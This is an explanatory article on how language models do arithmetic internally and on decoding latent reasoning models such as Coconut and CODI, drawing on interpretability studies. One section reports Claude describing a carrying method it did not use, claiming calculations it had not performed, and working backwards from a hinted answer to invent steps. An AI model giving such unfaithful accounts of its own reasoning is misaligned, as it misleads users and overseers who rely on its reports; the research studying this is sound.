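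More rule neurons applied to the problems Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a shortage of rules. But in total, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually during training, and they already accounted for most of its arithmetic at the earliest stage when it could do arithmetic well.

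### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, added 36 and 59 without writing any steps.

The model worked along two paths at once. One made a rough estimate, using features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" and "a sum near 92". The other found the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. This feature acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates another feature for sums ending in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. The estimate only needs to narrow the sum to ten consecutive whole numbers, because only one of them will end in 5.

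When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. They found no sign of this in the attribution graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own method of adding in its activations. An auditor who read the explanation would find no error, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to add the two numbers.

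The last-digit feature also works outside ordinary sums. It was active when the model was about to write the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This suggests that the model used a general method to find the year's last digit rather than recalling the citation.

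The same tools can test whether a model's longer written working matches the computation it performed. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

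### Whether the accounts conflict

The trigonometric and partial-rules accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would count a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 as following a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could describe it as reading a position on the 10-circle. A neuron that responds to a range of answers could likewise be reading the 100-circle or the line.

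The two accounts disagree about how the model gets from the question to the answer. If GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, it first represents the whole sum, and later layers read the answer from that representation. Separate rules alone would not require this step, because each neuron can directly make some answers more likely. The patching results favour the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, where a helix for the sum strongly affected the answer. The effect was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that a model uses together. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular representations matter but consider them part of a more complex mechanism.

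Claude's two paths are compatible with both accounts. Its last-digit features work like a 10-circle, and its estimate works like a line or a circle with a longer period, but the two paths also look like separate rules. None of the three studies found a model adding digit by digit and carrying, as children learn to do. That may depend partly on how the models receive numbers. Nikankin and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, studied models that receive each of the tested numbers as a single token, and both teams note that models that receive separate digits may need other methods.

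The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as an algorithm. A set of rules that gives the right answer for every pair of two-digit numbers works as well as an algorithm on those numbers, but it may fail on longer ones, whereas digit-by-digit addition works at any length. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which altered activations during addition and subtraction, concludes that there is still no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

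### Planning before the first written step

Solving a word problem also requires selecting what to calculate. Suppose Carmen's problem also gave the number of jigsaws she solved, but the question was only about crosswords and sudokus. A good solution would leave out the jigsaws, and a model that starts writing immediately has to determine in its activations that they are irrelevant.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of planning in a slightly modified GPT-2, trained from scratch on computer-generated problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. They kept the arithmetic easy by using numbers modulo 23. The harder set of problems had at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, far too many for the model to memorise, and none of the test patterns had appeared in training.

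The model solved 99% of test problems like those in its training. It also solved many that needed up to 32 operations, although its training problems needed at most 21. Its solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation.

The researchers trained probes to predict six things from the model's activations, including whether a quantity was needed for the answer, whether it depended on another quantity, and whether the model could calculate it next. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the probe for needed quantities was at least 94% accurate on ordinary test problems. A probe could also predict which quantities depended on which before the model had processed the question, although the solutions in the training data never required working out these dependencies for quantities irrelevant to the answer.

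High probe accuracy doesn't show that the model used this information, but the model's mistakes suggest that it did. The researchers changed the questions on some problems, which led the model to include more unnecessary calculations. On the harder set, the probe had marked about four in five of those unnecessary quantities as needed before the model wrote its first word, so the researchers could sometimes predict a flaw in the solution. When solutions were incorrect, the activations also often indicated that a quantity was ready to calculate when it wasn't.

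Larger models don't seem to plan their final answers this far ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B and a smaller model as the models wrote out their reasoning for 12 kinds of task. These included GSM8K, the MATH collection and AIME problems, which the researchers turned into multiple-choice questions so that the probes could predict the answer.

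One of the simplest tasks was to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. On easier tasks, the activations sometimes gave an early, rough indication of the answer, but the probe's predictions settled only near the end of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly prepare the next step and have no precise plan for the whole solution.

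This is consistent with the results on the backpack problems. A model can identify at the start that it needs the crossword and sudoku times but not the jigsaw time, without having computed the total, 70. If the larger models behave the same way on hard problems, they do much of the calculation as they write out their steps.

### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Researchers have also used these methods to explain why small transformers trained directly on questions and answers can't learn to multiply two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network this way, and it got fewer than 1% of products right. A 12-layer network did no better. But another two-layer network got 100% right after implicit chain-of-thought training, which gradually removes the written steps.

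The problem lies in the middle digits, because each depends on so many digits of the two numbers. Take 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965, starting from the right:

- The ones digit comes from one product, 1 × 5 = 5.
- The tens digit comes from two, 1 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 16, so the network writes 6 and carries 1.
- The hundreds digit comes from three, 1 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 18. With the carried 1 this makes 19, so the network writes 9 and carries 1.
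- The thousands digit comes from four, 1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48. With the carried 1 this makes 49, so the network writes 9 and carries 4.

Bai and colleagues call the totals before carrying, such as 19 and 49, running sums. A probe predicted them much more accurately from the successful network's activations than from the failed network's. The researchers also changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failed network, the answer's middle digits didn't respond properly to the earlier digits they depend on.

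In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer attends to just two digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer then collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit of the example, it retrieves the stored information for 1 × 0, 3 × 1 and 3 × 5, along with what it needs for the carry.

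The failed network first learned the ones and tens digits of the answer and, soon after, the first digit on the left. It later learned the hundreds digit but then stopped improving, even with more training.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained a network directly on questions and answers but also rewarded it for predicting the running sums in its activations. It reached 99% accuracy with two layers and no written steps. So a two-layer transformer can multiply four-digit numbers, but ordinary training fails to find the method.

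*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty comes from writing the digits in a single line and isn't part of multiplication itself. If the products of all pairs of digits are laid out in a grid, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can learn the task. But language models do receive text in a line, so this suggests a better design for multiplication and doesn't change why transformers struggle with it.

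Newer commercial models have evidently overcome the problem, since GPT-5.5 got nearly all such products right with reasoning turned off. Outsiders can't inspect its activations to see whether it stores products and collects them later, as the two-layer network does.

### Translating activations into text

All these studies depended on researchers knowing what to look for, such as a circle, a running sum or a needed quantity. Some newer methods instead use a language model to describe an activation in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats these methods as a separate approach because they neither break the activation into features nor change it.

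*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made from two copies of the model they were studying. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them for making the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain useful information. For Carmen's problem, a good description might mention that 30 and 40 minutes add up to 70.

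Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on three Claude models, including Opus 4.6, and found the descriptions readable and informative. But some descriptions made false claims about the text the model had been given, and further training didn't make this less common. The reward depends on the whole activation, so a description can be useful overall and still contain a wrong detail, which in mathematics could be a number that the model never computed.

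Patching could help catch such errors. A researcher could change 30 to 35 in the description, have the second copy rebuild the activation from the edited text, and then patch that activation into the original model. An answer of 75 would be good evidence that the model had stored 30 there and used it. Without such a test, the description may be legible but unfaithful to what the model computed, as a chain of thought may be.

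Other researchers train models on explanations from existing methods. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applies an established interpretability method to a model many times, then trains a second model to predict the results and put them into words. This could save a lot of work, but the second model is likely to learn any mistakes in the original method.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a single model to describe activations from several others, with a small adapter for each. The method might eventually help people compare how two companies' models solve the same problem. So far the researchers have tested it on classifying text, retrieving facts and summarising passages, none of which requires a long calculation.

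### How much the explanations cover

Each study measures its success differently, so the figures in the table don't form a ranking.

| Study | Task and network | How much the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition modulo 113, one-layer network | The formula explains 95% of the variation in the scores for possible answers |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Sums of numbers up to 99, GPT-J | Formulas for the top 1% of neurons work about 75% as well as the real neurons |
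| Nikankin and colleagues | Arithmetic with numbers up to 1,000, Llama3-8B | 91% of the most important neurons fit at least one rule |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Short prompts on many subjects, Claude 3.5 Haiku | The graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts |
| Bai and colleagues | Four-digit multiplication, two-layer network | A partial explanation, with no overall percentage |

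Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does, so the quarter in Anthropic's row does not mean that a quarter of the model's computation has been explained. The graphs also take the original model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to one part of the prompt rather than another.

Competition problems are much harder to trace than any of these tasks. The most complicated calculation Lindsey and colleagues describe is (4 + 5) × 3, where the model has to compute 9 as an intermediate step. The octopus problem from Greenblatt's tests needs 7 × 5 × 3, which is hardly more arithmetic, but the model also has to work out which numbers to multiply. To explain a correct answer of 105, a researcher would have to find how the network got from eight tentacles to those three numbers, or show that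 it remembered the answer.

Long solutions are even harder to interpret. In 2025, Anthropic estimated that understanding one graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At two hours per token, a 12,000-token solution would take 24,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. A researcher could save time by tracing only the important steps, but would first have to identify them. Better tools may automate more of this work.

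## Reading the hidden steps of latent reasoning models

A long written solution is hard to trace inside a network because the computation runs through thousands of forward passes. Latent reasoning models leave out the text, but the two most studied designs, Coconut and CODI, usually have only six internal states between the question and the answer. Researchers therefore have few states to examine, and they know that these states replaced written steps.

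### How Coconut and CODI work

Coconut, described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), feeds its last layer's activations back in as the next input instead of turning them into a token. A special marker after the question switches the model to this latent mode. After a fixed number of passes, a second marker switches it back to text, and it writes its answer. Each list of numbers the model feeds back is a latent token because it takes up a position in the sequence, as a word would.

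Coconut's training works like implicit chain-of-thought training, except that developers replace the written steps with latent tokens instead of only removing them. On arithmetic problems, they replace one written step with two latent tokens at each stage. After three stages, only six latent tokens would come between Carmen's question and the answer, 70.

The training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text, not for what its latent tokens contain, so these tokens should come to hold whatever helps with the later steps. The gradual replacement was essential. Coconut solved 34.1% of GSM8K problems with it, but only 14.4% when Hao and colleagues trained the model in the final format from the start, which was below the 16.5% solved by a model that answered immediately.

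Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced CODI, in which one model learns two tasks side by side. As the teacher, it learns to write out the steps, and as the student, it goes through six latent tokens before it answers. Training also pushes the student's activations at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer, to match the teacher's in every layer. The teacher has the written 30 and 40 to draw on there, so the student has to reach a similar state without them.

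The teacher's text leaves out the last equation, 30 + 40 = 70. If it were included, the teacher could copy the 70 instead of adding, and the student would learn from activations that contained little reasoning. Including the last equation reduced the student's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. CODI's 43.7% almost matched the 44.1% of a GPT-2 model that wrote its steps, and CODI answered in about a third of the time.

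Recurrent-depth models instead add computation by repeating layers within each pass. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights, called Huginn. It has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats and two closing layers, so with ten repeats each pass goes through 2 + 4 × 10 + 2 = 44 layers. The number of repeats varies at random during training, according to *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026), which builds on Huginn.

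Huginn still writes ordinary tokens, but it repeats layers to do more computation before each one. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that repeating layers doesn't lengthen the sequence, as adding latent tokens does. Huginn learned without special training data, whereas Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. OpenAI's Astra reportedly reuses layers too, which would make it closer to Huginn than to Coconut.

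### Whether the models need their latent tokens

Decoding a latent token reveals little about how a model solves problems if the model would give the same answer without it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore inserted the end marker early and compared the resulting answer with the model's answer after all six latent tokens.

In one arithmetic problem, Baldur fetches 5 pails of water every morning and 6 every afternoon, and each pail holds 5 litres. The model answered 85 with zero or one latent tokens, 55 with two, 165 with three, and 55 again with four, five or six. The correct answer, 55, first appeared after two latent tokens but became stable only after four, so the model needed four of its six.

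They ran the same test on two sets of logic puzzles, ProsQA and PrOntoQA. A puzzle might state that Rex is a dax, that all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and that all wugs are blickets, then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The real puzzles contain many more statements, most of them irrelevant. The table shows how much of its reasoning each model needed, on average, before its answer stopped changing.

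| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8k-Aug) | ProsQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps, GPT-2 | 99% | 98% | 47% |
| Written steps, Llama | 91% | 75% | 55% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 69% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Coconut, Llama | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 54% | 4% | 0.5% |
| CODI, Llama | 38% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI nearly always had their final answer before the first latent token. Replacing every latent token with an average over many puzzles changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. On arithmetic, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 points.

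Coconut had nevertheless scored far higher on ProsQA than a GPT-2 model that answered immediately, with 98.0% against 76.0%. But only Coconut had learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained a single model to answer in all three ways: immediately, after written steps, and after latent tokens, as Coconut does. It was 94.2% correct both when it answered immediately and when it used latent tokens. For the other models, the gap between these two ways of answering was at most 0.4 points on either set of puzzles. Training on written solutions had improved the model, and using latent tokens to answer added almost nothing.

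Hao and colleagues' own results also suggest this. GPT-2 reached 95.5% on ProsQA with Coconut's staged training but no latent tokens, compared with 97.0% for Coconut. PrOntoQA had a shortcut as well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a model could solve every puzzle by repeatedly moving to the category that belonged to the largest number of broader categories. It could identify that category by counting how often each name appeared.

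The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. In the models trained to answer in all three ways, latent tokens gave little advantage there either:

| Model | Immediate answer | Latent tokens | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |
| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |

Cywiński and colleagues (2025) devised this three-way comparison and found a gain of 4.9 points for CODI on Llama. Dilgren and Wiegreffe instead found a loss of 2.4 points.

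However, learning three ways to answer seems to have made the models worse at using latent tokens. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained CODI on Llama in the usual way, it scored 56.0%, compared with 33.7% in the table. The comparison may therefore underestimate what latent tokens can do. Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by training separate models with the same staged removal of written steps. On GSM8K, those models scored 21.6% with no latent tokens, 24.1% with meaningless pause tokens and 34.1% with Coconut's latent tokens. Latent tokens therefore probably help with arithmetic, but by less than a comparison with a model that never learned from written steps would suggest.

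### Turning latent tokens back into words

At the end of a normal pass, a network compares its last-layer activations with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The tokens that match most closely get the highest scores. A model in latent mode skips this comparison, but a researcher can still run it to see which tokens the model would have been most likely to write. This method is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens.

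For Carmen's problem, the projection from Coconut on GPT-2 reveals more than the 30, the 40 and the 70. Some of the numbers that produce them also appear, just below the top match:

| Internal state | Closest matches, in order | Part of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer marker, 3, 10 | The two numbers for the crosswords |
| 2 | 30 | 3 × 10 |
| 3 | End-of-text marker, full stop, "whereas" | None |
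| 4 | Answer marker, 5, 8 | The two numbers for the sudokus |
| 5 | 40 | 5 × 8 |
| 6 | Answer marker, 30 | A number for the final sum |
| 7 | 70 | 30 + 40 |

The model feeds the first six states back as latent tokens, and the marker that ends latent mode follows the seventh. The states contain no visible multiplication or addition signs, so a reader has to infer the operations from the numbers.

One clear example could be a lucky find, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program to look for whole solutions in 1,194 test problems. The program starts from a gold reasoning trace, a known correct sequence of steps, and works backwards. For Carmen's problem, it looks for 70 among the ten closest matches at the answer, then for 30 and 40 at earlier positions. It then looks for 3 and 10 before the 30, and for 5 and 8 before the 40. The trace counts as found only if every number appears in a suitable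 order.

The latent tokens of Coconut on GPT-2 contained the dataset's own solution in 54% of the problems it answered correctly. Many problems have several solutions, and the figure rose to 65% when any known solution counted. It reached 93% when the program could also take numbers from the question instead of having to find them in the latent tokens. The other three models reached 65–71% when the program could do this but only 8–17% when it couldn't, because their latent tokens seldom contained the numbers in the question.

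### Checking for coincidences

The program searches 70 tokens, ten matches at each of seven positions, and many of them are small numbers. A loose enough search could find almost any short calculation among them. To measure this risk, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched instead for solutions of the same length from five other problems. They found at least one of the five in only 2–8% of cases, so chance can't explain rates of 65–93%.

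This baseline is useful but fairly easy to beat. Solutions from other problems mostly contain unrelated numbers, while a model working on Carmen's problem is likely to have her numbers in its activations whatever method it uses. A harder test would look for wrong solutions made from her numbers, such as 3 × 5 = 15, 8 × 10 = 80 and 15 + 80 = 95.

On problems that the models got wrong, the program still found a correct solution 24–36% of the time. One of these problems asks how much money Bailey started with if she receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. Coconut computed 5 × 8 = 40 but then answered 140, as if she had been losing the money. The correct answer, 60, was only the sixth-closest match. The decoded numbers let readers trace the mistake to the last step.

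Part of the gap between 65–93% for correct answers and 24–36% for wrong ones comes from the search itself, not from wrong answers having less readable reasoning. The search fails if the correct answer isn't among the ten closest matches at the end, and for Coconut on GPT-2 it was there in only 46.5% of the wrong cases. If the 36% for this model covers all its wrong answers, the program succeeded in about 77% of the cases where it could have, which is much closer to 93%.

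A search can fail even when the model used an ordinary method. In one problem, Bo has 40 crabs, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic. The known solutions added Bo's and Monic's crabs first, to get 76. Coconut's latent tokens contained 36 and 46 but not 76, so the program missed the solution. The model probably added all three numbers at once to get the correct total, 122.

Longer solutions were harder to recover. In the workshop version of the paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that the success rate for Coconut on GPT-2 fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones, and CODI's fell from 85% to 20%. The five-step figures are rough because there were only 13 such problems for Coconut and 20 for CODI.

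### Changing the question to test a decoded step

The backward search needs a known solution, which a researcher won't have for a new problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore designed another method, which proposes calculations that could have produced a decoded number and then tests them by editing the question.

If the decoded 30 in Carmen's problem really is 3 × 10, changing the 3 crosswords to 4 should turn it into 40, and the number for the sudokus should stay the same.

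In one of the paper's own examples, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. The total number of medals awarded is 10 times what the two have together. The solution is 22 − 5 = 17, then 22 + 17 = 39, then 39 × 10 = 390. One of CODI's latent tokens decodes to 17, which could be 22 − 5 but could also be 5 + 22 − 10. Editing the question separates the two explanations:

| Edit to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | What CODI's latent token showed |
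|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The method makes three such edits for each step, and a solution passes only if every step passes. When one successful edit per step was enough, the method found a complete solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly. This fell to 84% when two edits had to succeed and 67% when all three had to.

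The wrong explanation of Ali's medals, 5 + 22 − 10, would have passed the loosest standard because one of its three predictions was right. The strictest standard can wrongly fail a step, because the model may follow the same method after an edit but miscalculate. The 84% and 67% figures are therefore more informative than the 93%.

The success rate was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers. This supports a link between readable reasoning and correct answers better than the backward search does, because this method starts from the model's own answer and doesn't need the correct one. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model may skip a step when it goes wrong. However, they could use only 460 problems, because each number had to be a single token and appear only once.

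Moving from GPT-2 to Llama, which is about ten times larger, changed CODI's results by no more than 8 points, but Coconut's fell by up to 49. The larger Coconut model may do most of its reasoning while processing the question, which would leave less to read in the latent tokens. It needed only 23% of those tokens, and replacing them with averages lowered its score by just 5.8 points. The larger drop for Coconut therefore does not necessarily mean that the model reasons in a less readable way.

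### Whether the decoded numbers affect the answer

Editing the question shows that the decoded 17 depends on the 22 and the 5. It doesn't show that the answer, 390, depends on the 17, because the network could compute the answer separately. Dilgren and Wiegreffe make no causal claim for either of their methods. Testing whether the answer depends on the latent token requires changing the token itself.

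According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues did this with patching. They found that CODI on Llama stored the first two results of a three-step problem in its third and fifth latent tokens, and that the model needed those results to perform as well as it did. If Carmen's problem followed this pattern, the third token would hold 30 and the fifth would hold 40.

In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model on a task in which each step depends on the one before. The task is to start with one number, multiply it by the next, add 1 and keep the remainder after dividing by 50, then repeat with each remaining number. With the inputs 3, 7 and 4, the first result is 3 × 7 + 1 = 22. The second step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, which leaves a remainder of 39.

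The equivalent of the 22 was readable in all six latent tokens. To test whether the answer depended on it, the researchers changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the marker that begins latent mode could bring back every correct answer, and restoring them at the first latent token brought back about 80%. Restoring them at the later latent tokens had no effect, so a number can stay readable in tokens where it no longer affects the answer.

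When they changed the last input instead, restoring latent tokens never helped, but restoring the activations at the answer position did. The model evidently uses latent tokens to compute 22 and multiplies by 4 only just before answering. CODI's training makes this plausible, because the teacher also has to work out the last step at that point.

With three steps, both intermediate results were readable, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two were. Liang and Pan explain this by how much information about earlier steps the model has to keep. If an input is 25, the remainder after multiplying by it and dividing by 50 depends only on whether the previous result was odd or even, so the model needs to keep nothing else. When they divided by a prime number instead of 50, multiplication no longer lost information in this way. Accuracy then fell, and the intermediate results became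 hard or impossible to read.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, extended such tests to models with up to 8 billion weights. They found that latent tokens resemble the model's activations when it writes out the same steps, and that a simple formula can convert one into the other. They conclude that latent tokens are faithful, compressed versions of written steps.

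Their interventions give that conclusion only limited support. Removing all the latent tokens changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with another problem's latent tokens changed 2.5%, whereas swapping in another problem's written chain of thought changed 95%. Most answers in this study therefore seem to have come mainly from the question. Small edits to an early latent token, calculated to favour the correct answer, changed 21.5% or 24.1% of answers, depending on the method. These edits show that latent tokens can influence an answer, but because they were designed to steer the model, they don't reveal what it normally stores in those tokens.

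### Do latent models search in parallel?

A latent token could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. In the puzzle about Rex, a model that writes out its reasoning has to continue with either "wug" or "zug". A latent token could represent both, and the next one could represent everything that follows from either. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search.

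Hao and colleagues concluded that Coconut does this. They stopped it after one or two latent tokens, had it continue in words, and measured how likely it was to name each category. In one puzzle, the most likely category after one latent token was "lempus", at 33%. After two, it was "rorpus", at 87%. "Rorpus" can be reached from "grimpus" but not directly from "lempus", so the model had apparently kept "grimpus" open as a possibility.

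Dilgren and Wiegreffe object that Coconut's training includes stages in which it continues in words after a few latent tokens. The experiment therefore shows what the model writes when it has to continue in words. The same model can give its final answer without any latent tokens. They also found that the latent tokens usually favoured the final answer over other categories, which doesn't look like a search in progress.

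In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) largely settle the disagreement by comparing training methods. They further trained four pretrained models of up to 1.7 billion weights as Coconut models. Removing the latent tokens then lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most 1 point. On five-step puzzles, the GPT-2 version favoured the final answer from the start, while a model that wrote its steps favoured each correct next category in turn.

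Small models that learned to use latent tokens with no earlier training on ordinary text behaved differently. Their latent tokens gave most weight to the correct next category but kept some for the alternatives, as a parallel search would. Without latent tokens, a two-layer model's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Some of that fall may be an artefact. Training taught these models to name the first category on the path after one latent token, the second after two, and so on, so a model with no latent tokens may just have named a category too early on the path.

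The studies are therefore compatible. Parallel search in latent tokens is possible, and small models trained from scratch show signs of it. Pretrained models that later learned to use latent tokens, including the kind Hao and colleagues tested, don't need such a search to solve these puzzles. None of the experiments rules out that these models search while processing the question.

Pretraining may be part of the reason, because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that a pretrained network given an equal blend of several tokens usually narrows them down by its last layers. They also tested Soft Thinking, a technique that feeds an ordinary model a blend of its likely next tokens. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, processed the blend almost exactly as it processed the most likely token alone. The blends often mixed punctuation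 marks or prepositions, so they rarely represented different ways to solve a problem.

### How far the results apply

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that current latent reasoning models are more interpretable than people had assumed. Their evidence is good for Coconut and CODI on school arithmetic. But these are small models, and the best of the four solved only 56% of the problems. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied both designs to a model with 4 billion weights, which is still small by current standards.

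The training is a more serious reason for caution. Coconut's latent tokens replaced written equations, and CODI's student imitated a teacher that wrote them, so both methods encourage a model to keep the steps a person would write. GPT-2 also uses the same stored lists of numbers to read input tokens and to choose output tokens. As Chang and colleagues point out, feeding back a latent token close to the list for "30" has almost the same effect as writing "30". Vocabulary projection should therefore work unusually well on such a model.

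Huginn's repeated layers were not trained to imitate written steps, and they are much harder to read. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu and colleagues applied vocabulary projection and a variant of it to Huginn's internal states. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the paper found evidence that Huginn neither works through recognisable steps nor gradually improves one answer. The projections also became less meaningful as the number of repeats grew. Geiping and colleagues had found that Huginn's states follow distinct geometric patterns as the layers repeat, so the computation has some structure, but nobody has translated it into steps.

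Huginn differs from Coconut in both design and training, so this comparison can't show which of these differences makes Huginn hard to read. A better test would be to train a Coconut-style model without any written solutions and then try to decode it. So far that has been difficult, because when Hao and colleagues trained a Coconut model without first giving it written steps and removing them in stages, it did no better on arithmetic than a model that answered immediately.

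## What the evidence does to claims of progress

Hao and colleagues could measure what Coconut's latent tokens contributed because they trained versions of the model that differed in little besides those tokens. Such a comparison is rarely possible with commercial models. A new commercial model usually has different training, a larger token budget and better tools, so a higher mathematics score could have several causes.

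### What a higher score could mean

The table lists six claims that people might base on a higher score, with a comparison that would test each one.

| Claim about the new model | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| It solves more problems | Old and new models on the same unpublished problems, with the same tools and budget |
| It computes more in one forward pass | No-CoT accuracy of both models on the same new problems |
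| It makes better use of written reasoning | How much writing adds to each model's score, with the same number of tokens |
| It gains from more computing during the test | The new model at several token limits and numbers of attempts |
| It gains from better tools | The new model with the old tools, the new tools and none |
| It is better at mathematics in general | Both models on several kinds of mathematics, chosen before anyone sees the scores |

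Even a spectacular result needs to be compared with what the old model can do. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* discusses a discovery by an unreleased OpenAI model. ChatGPT 5.5, which was already public, later produced the same result. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier. Comparing the two models' success rates could test this. If the new model found the result in 50 of 100 attempts and the old one in 2 of 100, the discovery wouldn't be evidence of a new ability, but the improvement would still be large.

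A company can also raise a score without changing the model. GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many of the easier FrontierMath problems at least once in 32 runs as it did in an average run. With access to Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, and OpenAI warned readers not to compare this score with those of models without tools.

A rise in accuracy without chain of thought is harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 did far better than GPT-5.2 on nested arithmetic with reasoning turned off, but its network may not be deeper, because better use of the same layers would have the same effect.

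Breadth needs separate tests too, as GPT-6 Astra's very different results on Tier 4 and the Erdős problems show.

### Splitting one gain

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Coconut models could answer with or without written steps, so comparing their scores can help separate gains in immediate answering from gains that depend on written steps. Out of every 100 arithmetic problems, the GPT-2 version solved about 22 immediately and 41 with written steps, while the larger Llama version solved about 29 and 59. Llama was about 18 problems ahead with written steps and 7 ahead without them.

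The simplest way to divide Llama's 18-problem lead over GPT-2 is by subtraction. Llama solved 7 more problems than GPT-2 when both answered immediately. Writing before answering added 30 problems for Llama and 19 for GPT-2, and that difference accounts for the other 11.

Subtraction does not account for a model with higher no-CoT accuracy having fewer problems left for writing to help with. GPT-2 failed 78 problems when it answered immediately, and it solved 19 of them (24%) with writing. Llama failed 71 and solved 30 of them (42%) with writing. If writing had helped with only 24% of Llama's failures, Llama would have solved about 46 problems in total. On this calculation, 5 of the 18 problems by which Llama beat GPT-2 come from no-CoT ability and 13 from better use of writing.

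The result also depends on the order of the calculation. If GPT-2 had still solved 22 problems immediately but had solved 42% of the rest by writing, its total would have been 55. That attributes 14 problems of the gain to writing and the other 4 to no-CoT ability. All three calculations attribute most of the gain to writing, but the no-CoT share ranges from 4 to 7 problems. They also assume that writing never makes the model miss a problem it would have solved immediately.

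No such calculation can fully separate the two abilities, because a model produces each written line by running forward passes. A model that can multiply 37 × 17 in one pass can write a shorter solution with fewer chances to make a mistake. Better no-CoT ability can therefore raise the score with writing more than the score without writing.

### Jumps that depend on the scale

The scoring method can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If a grader awards a tenth of the marks for each correct step, the model's average mark equals that chance. An all-or-nothing test gives credit only when all ten steps are right.

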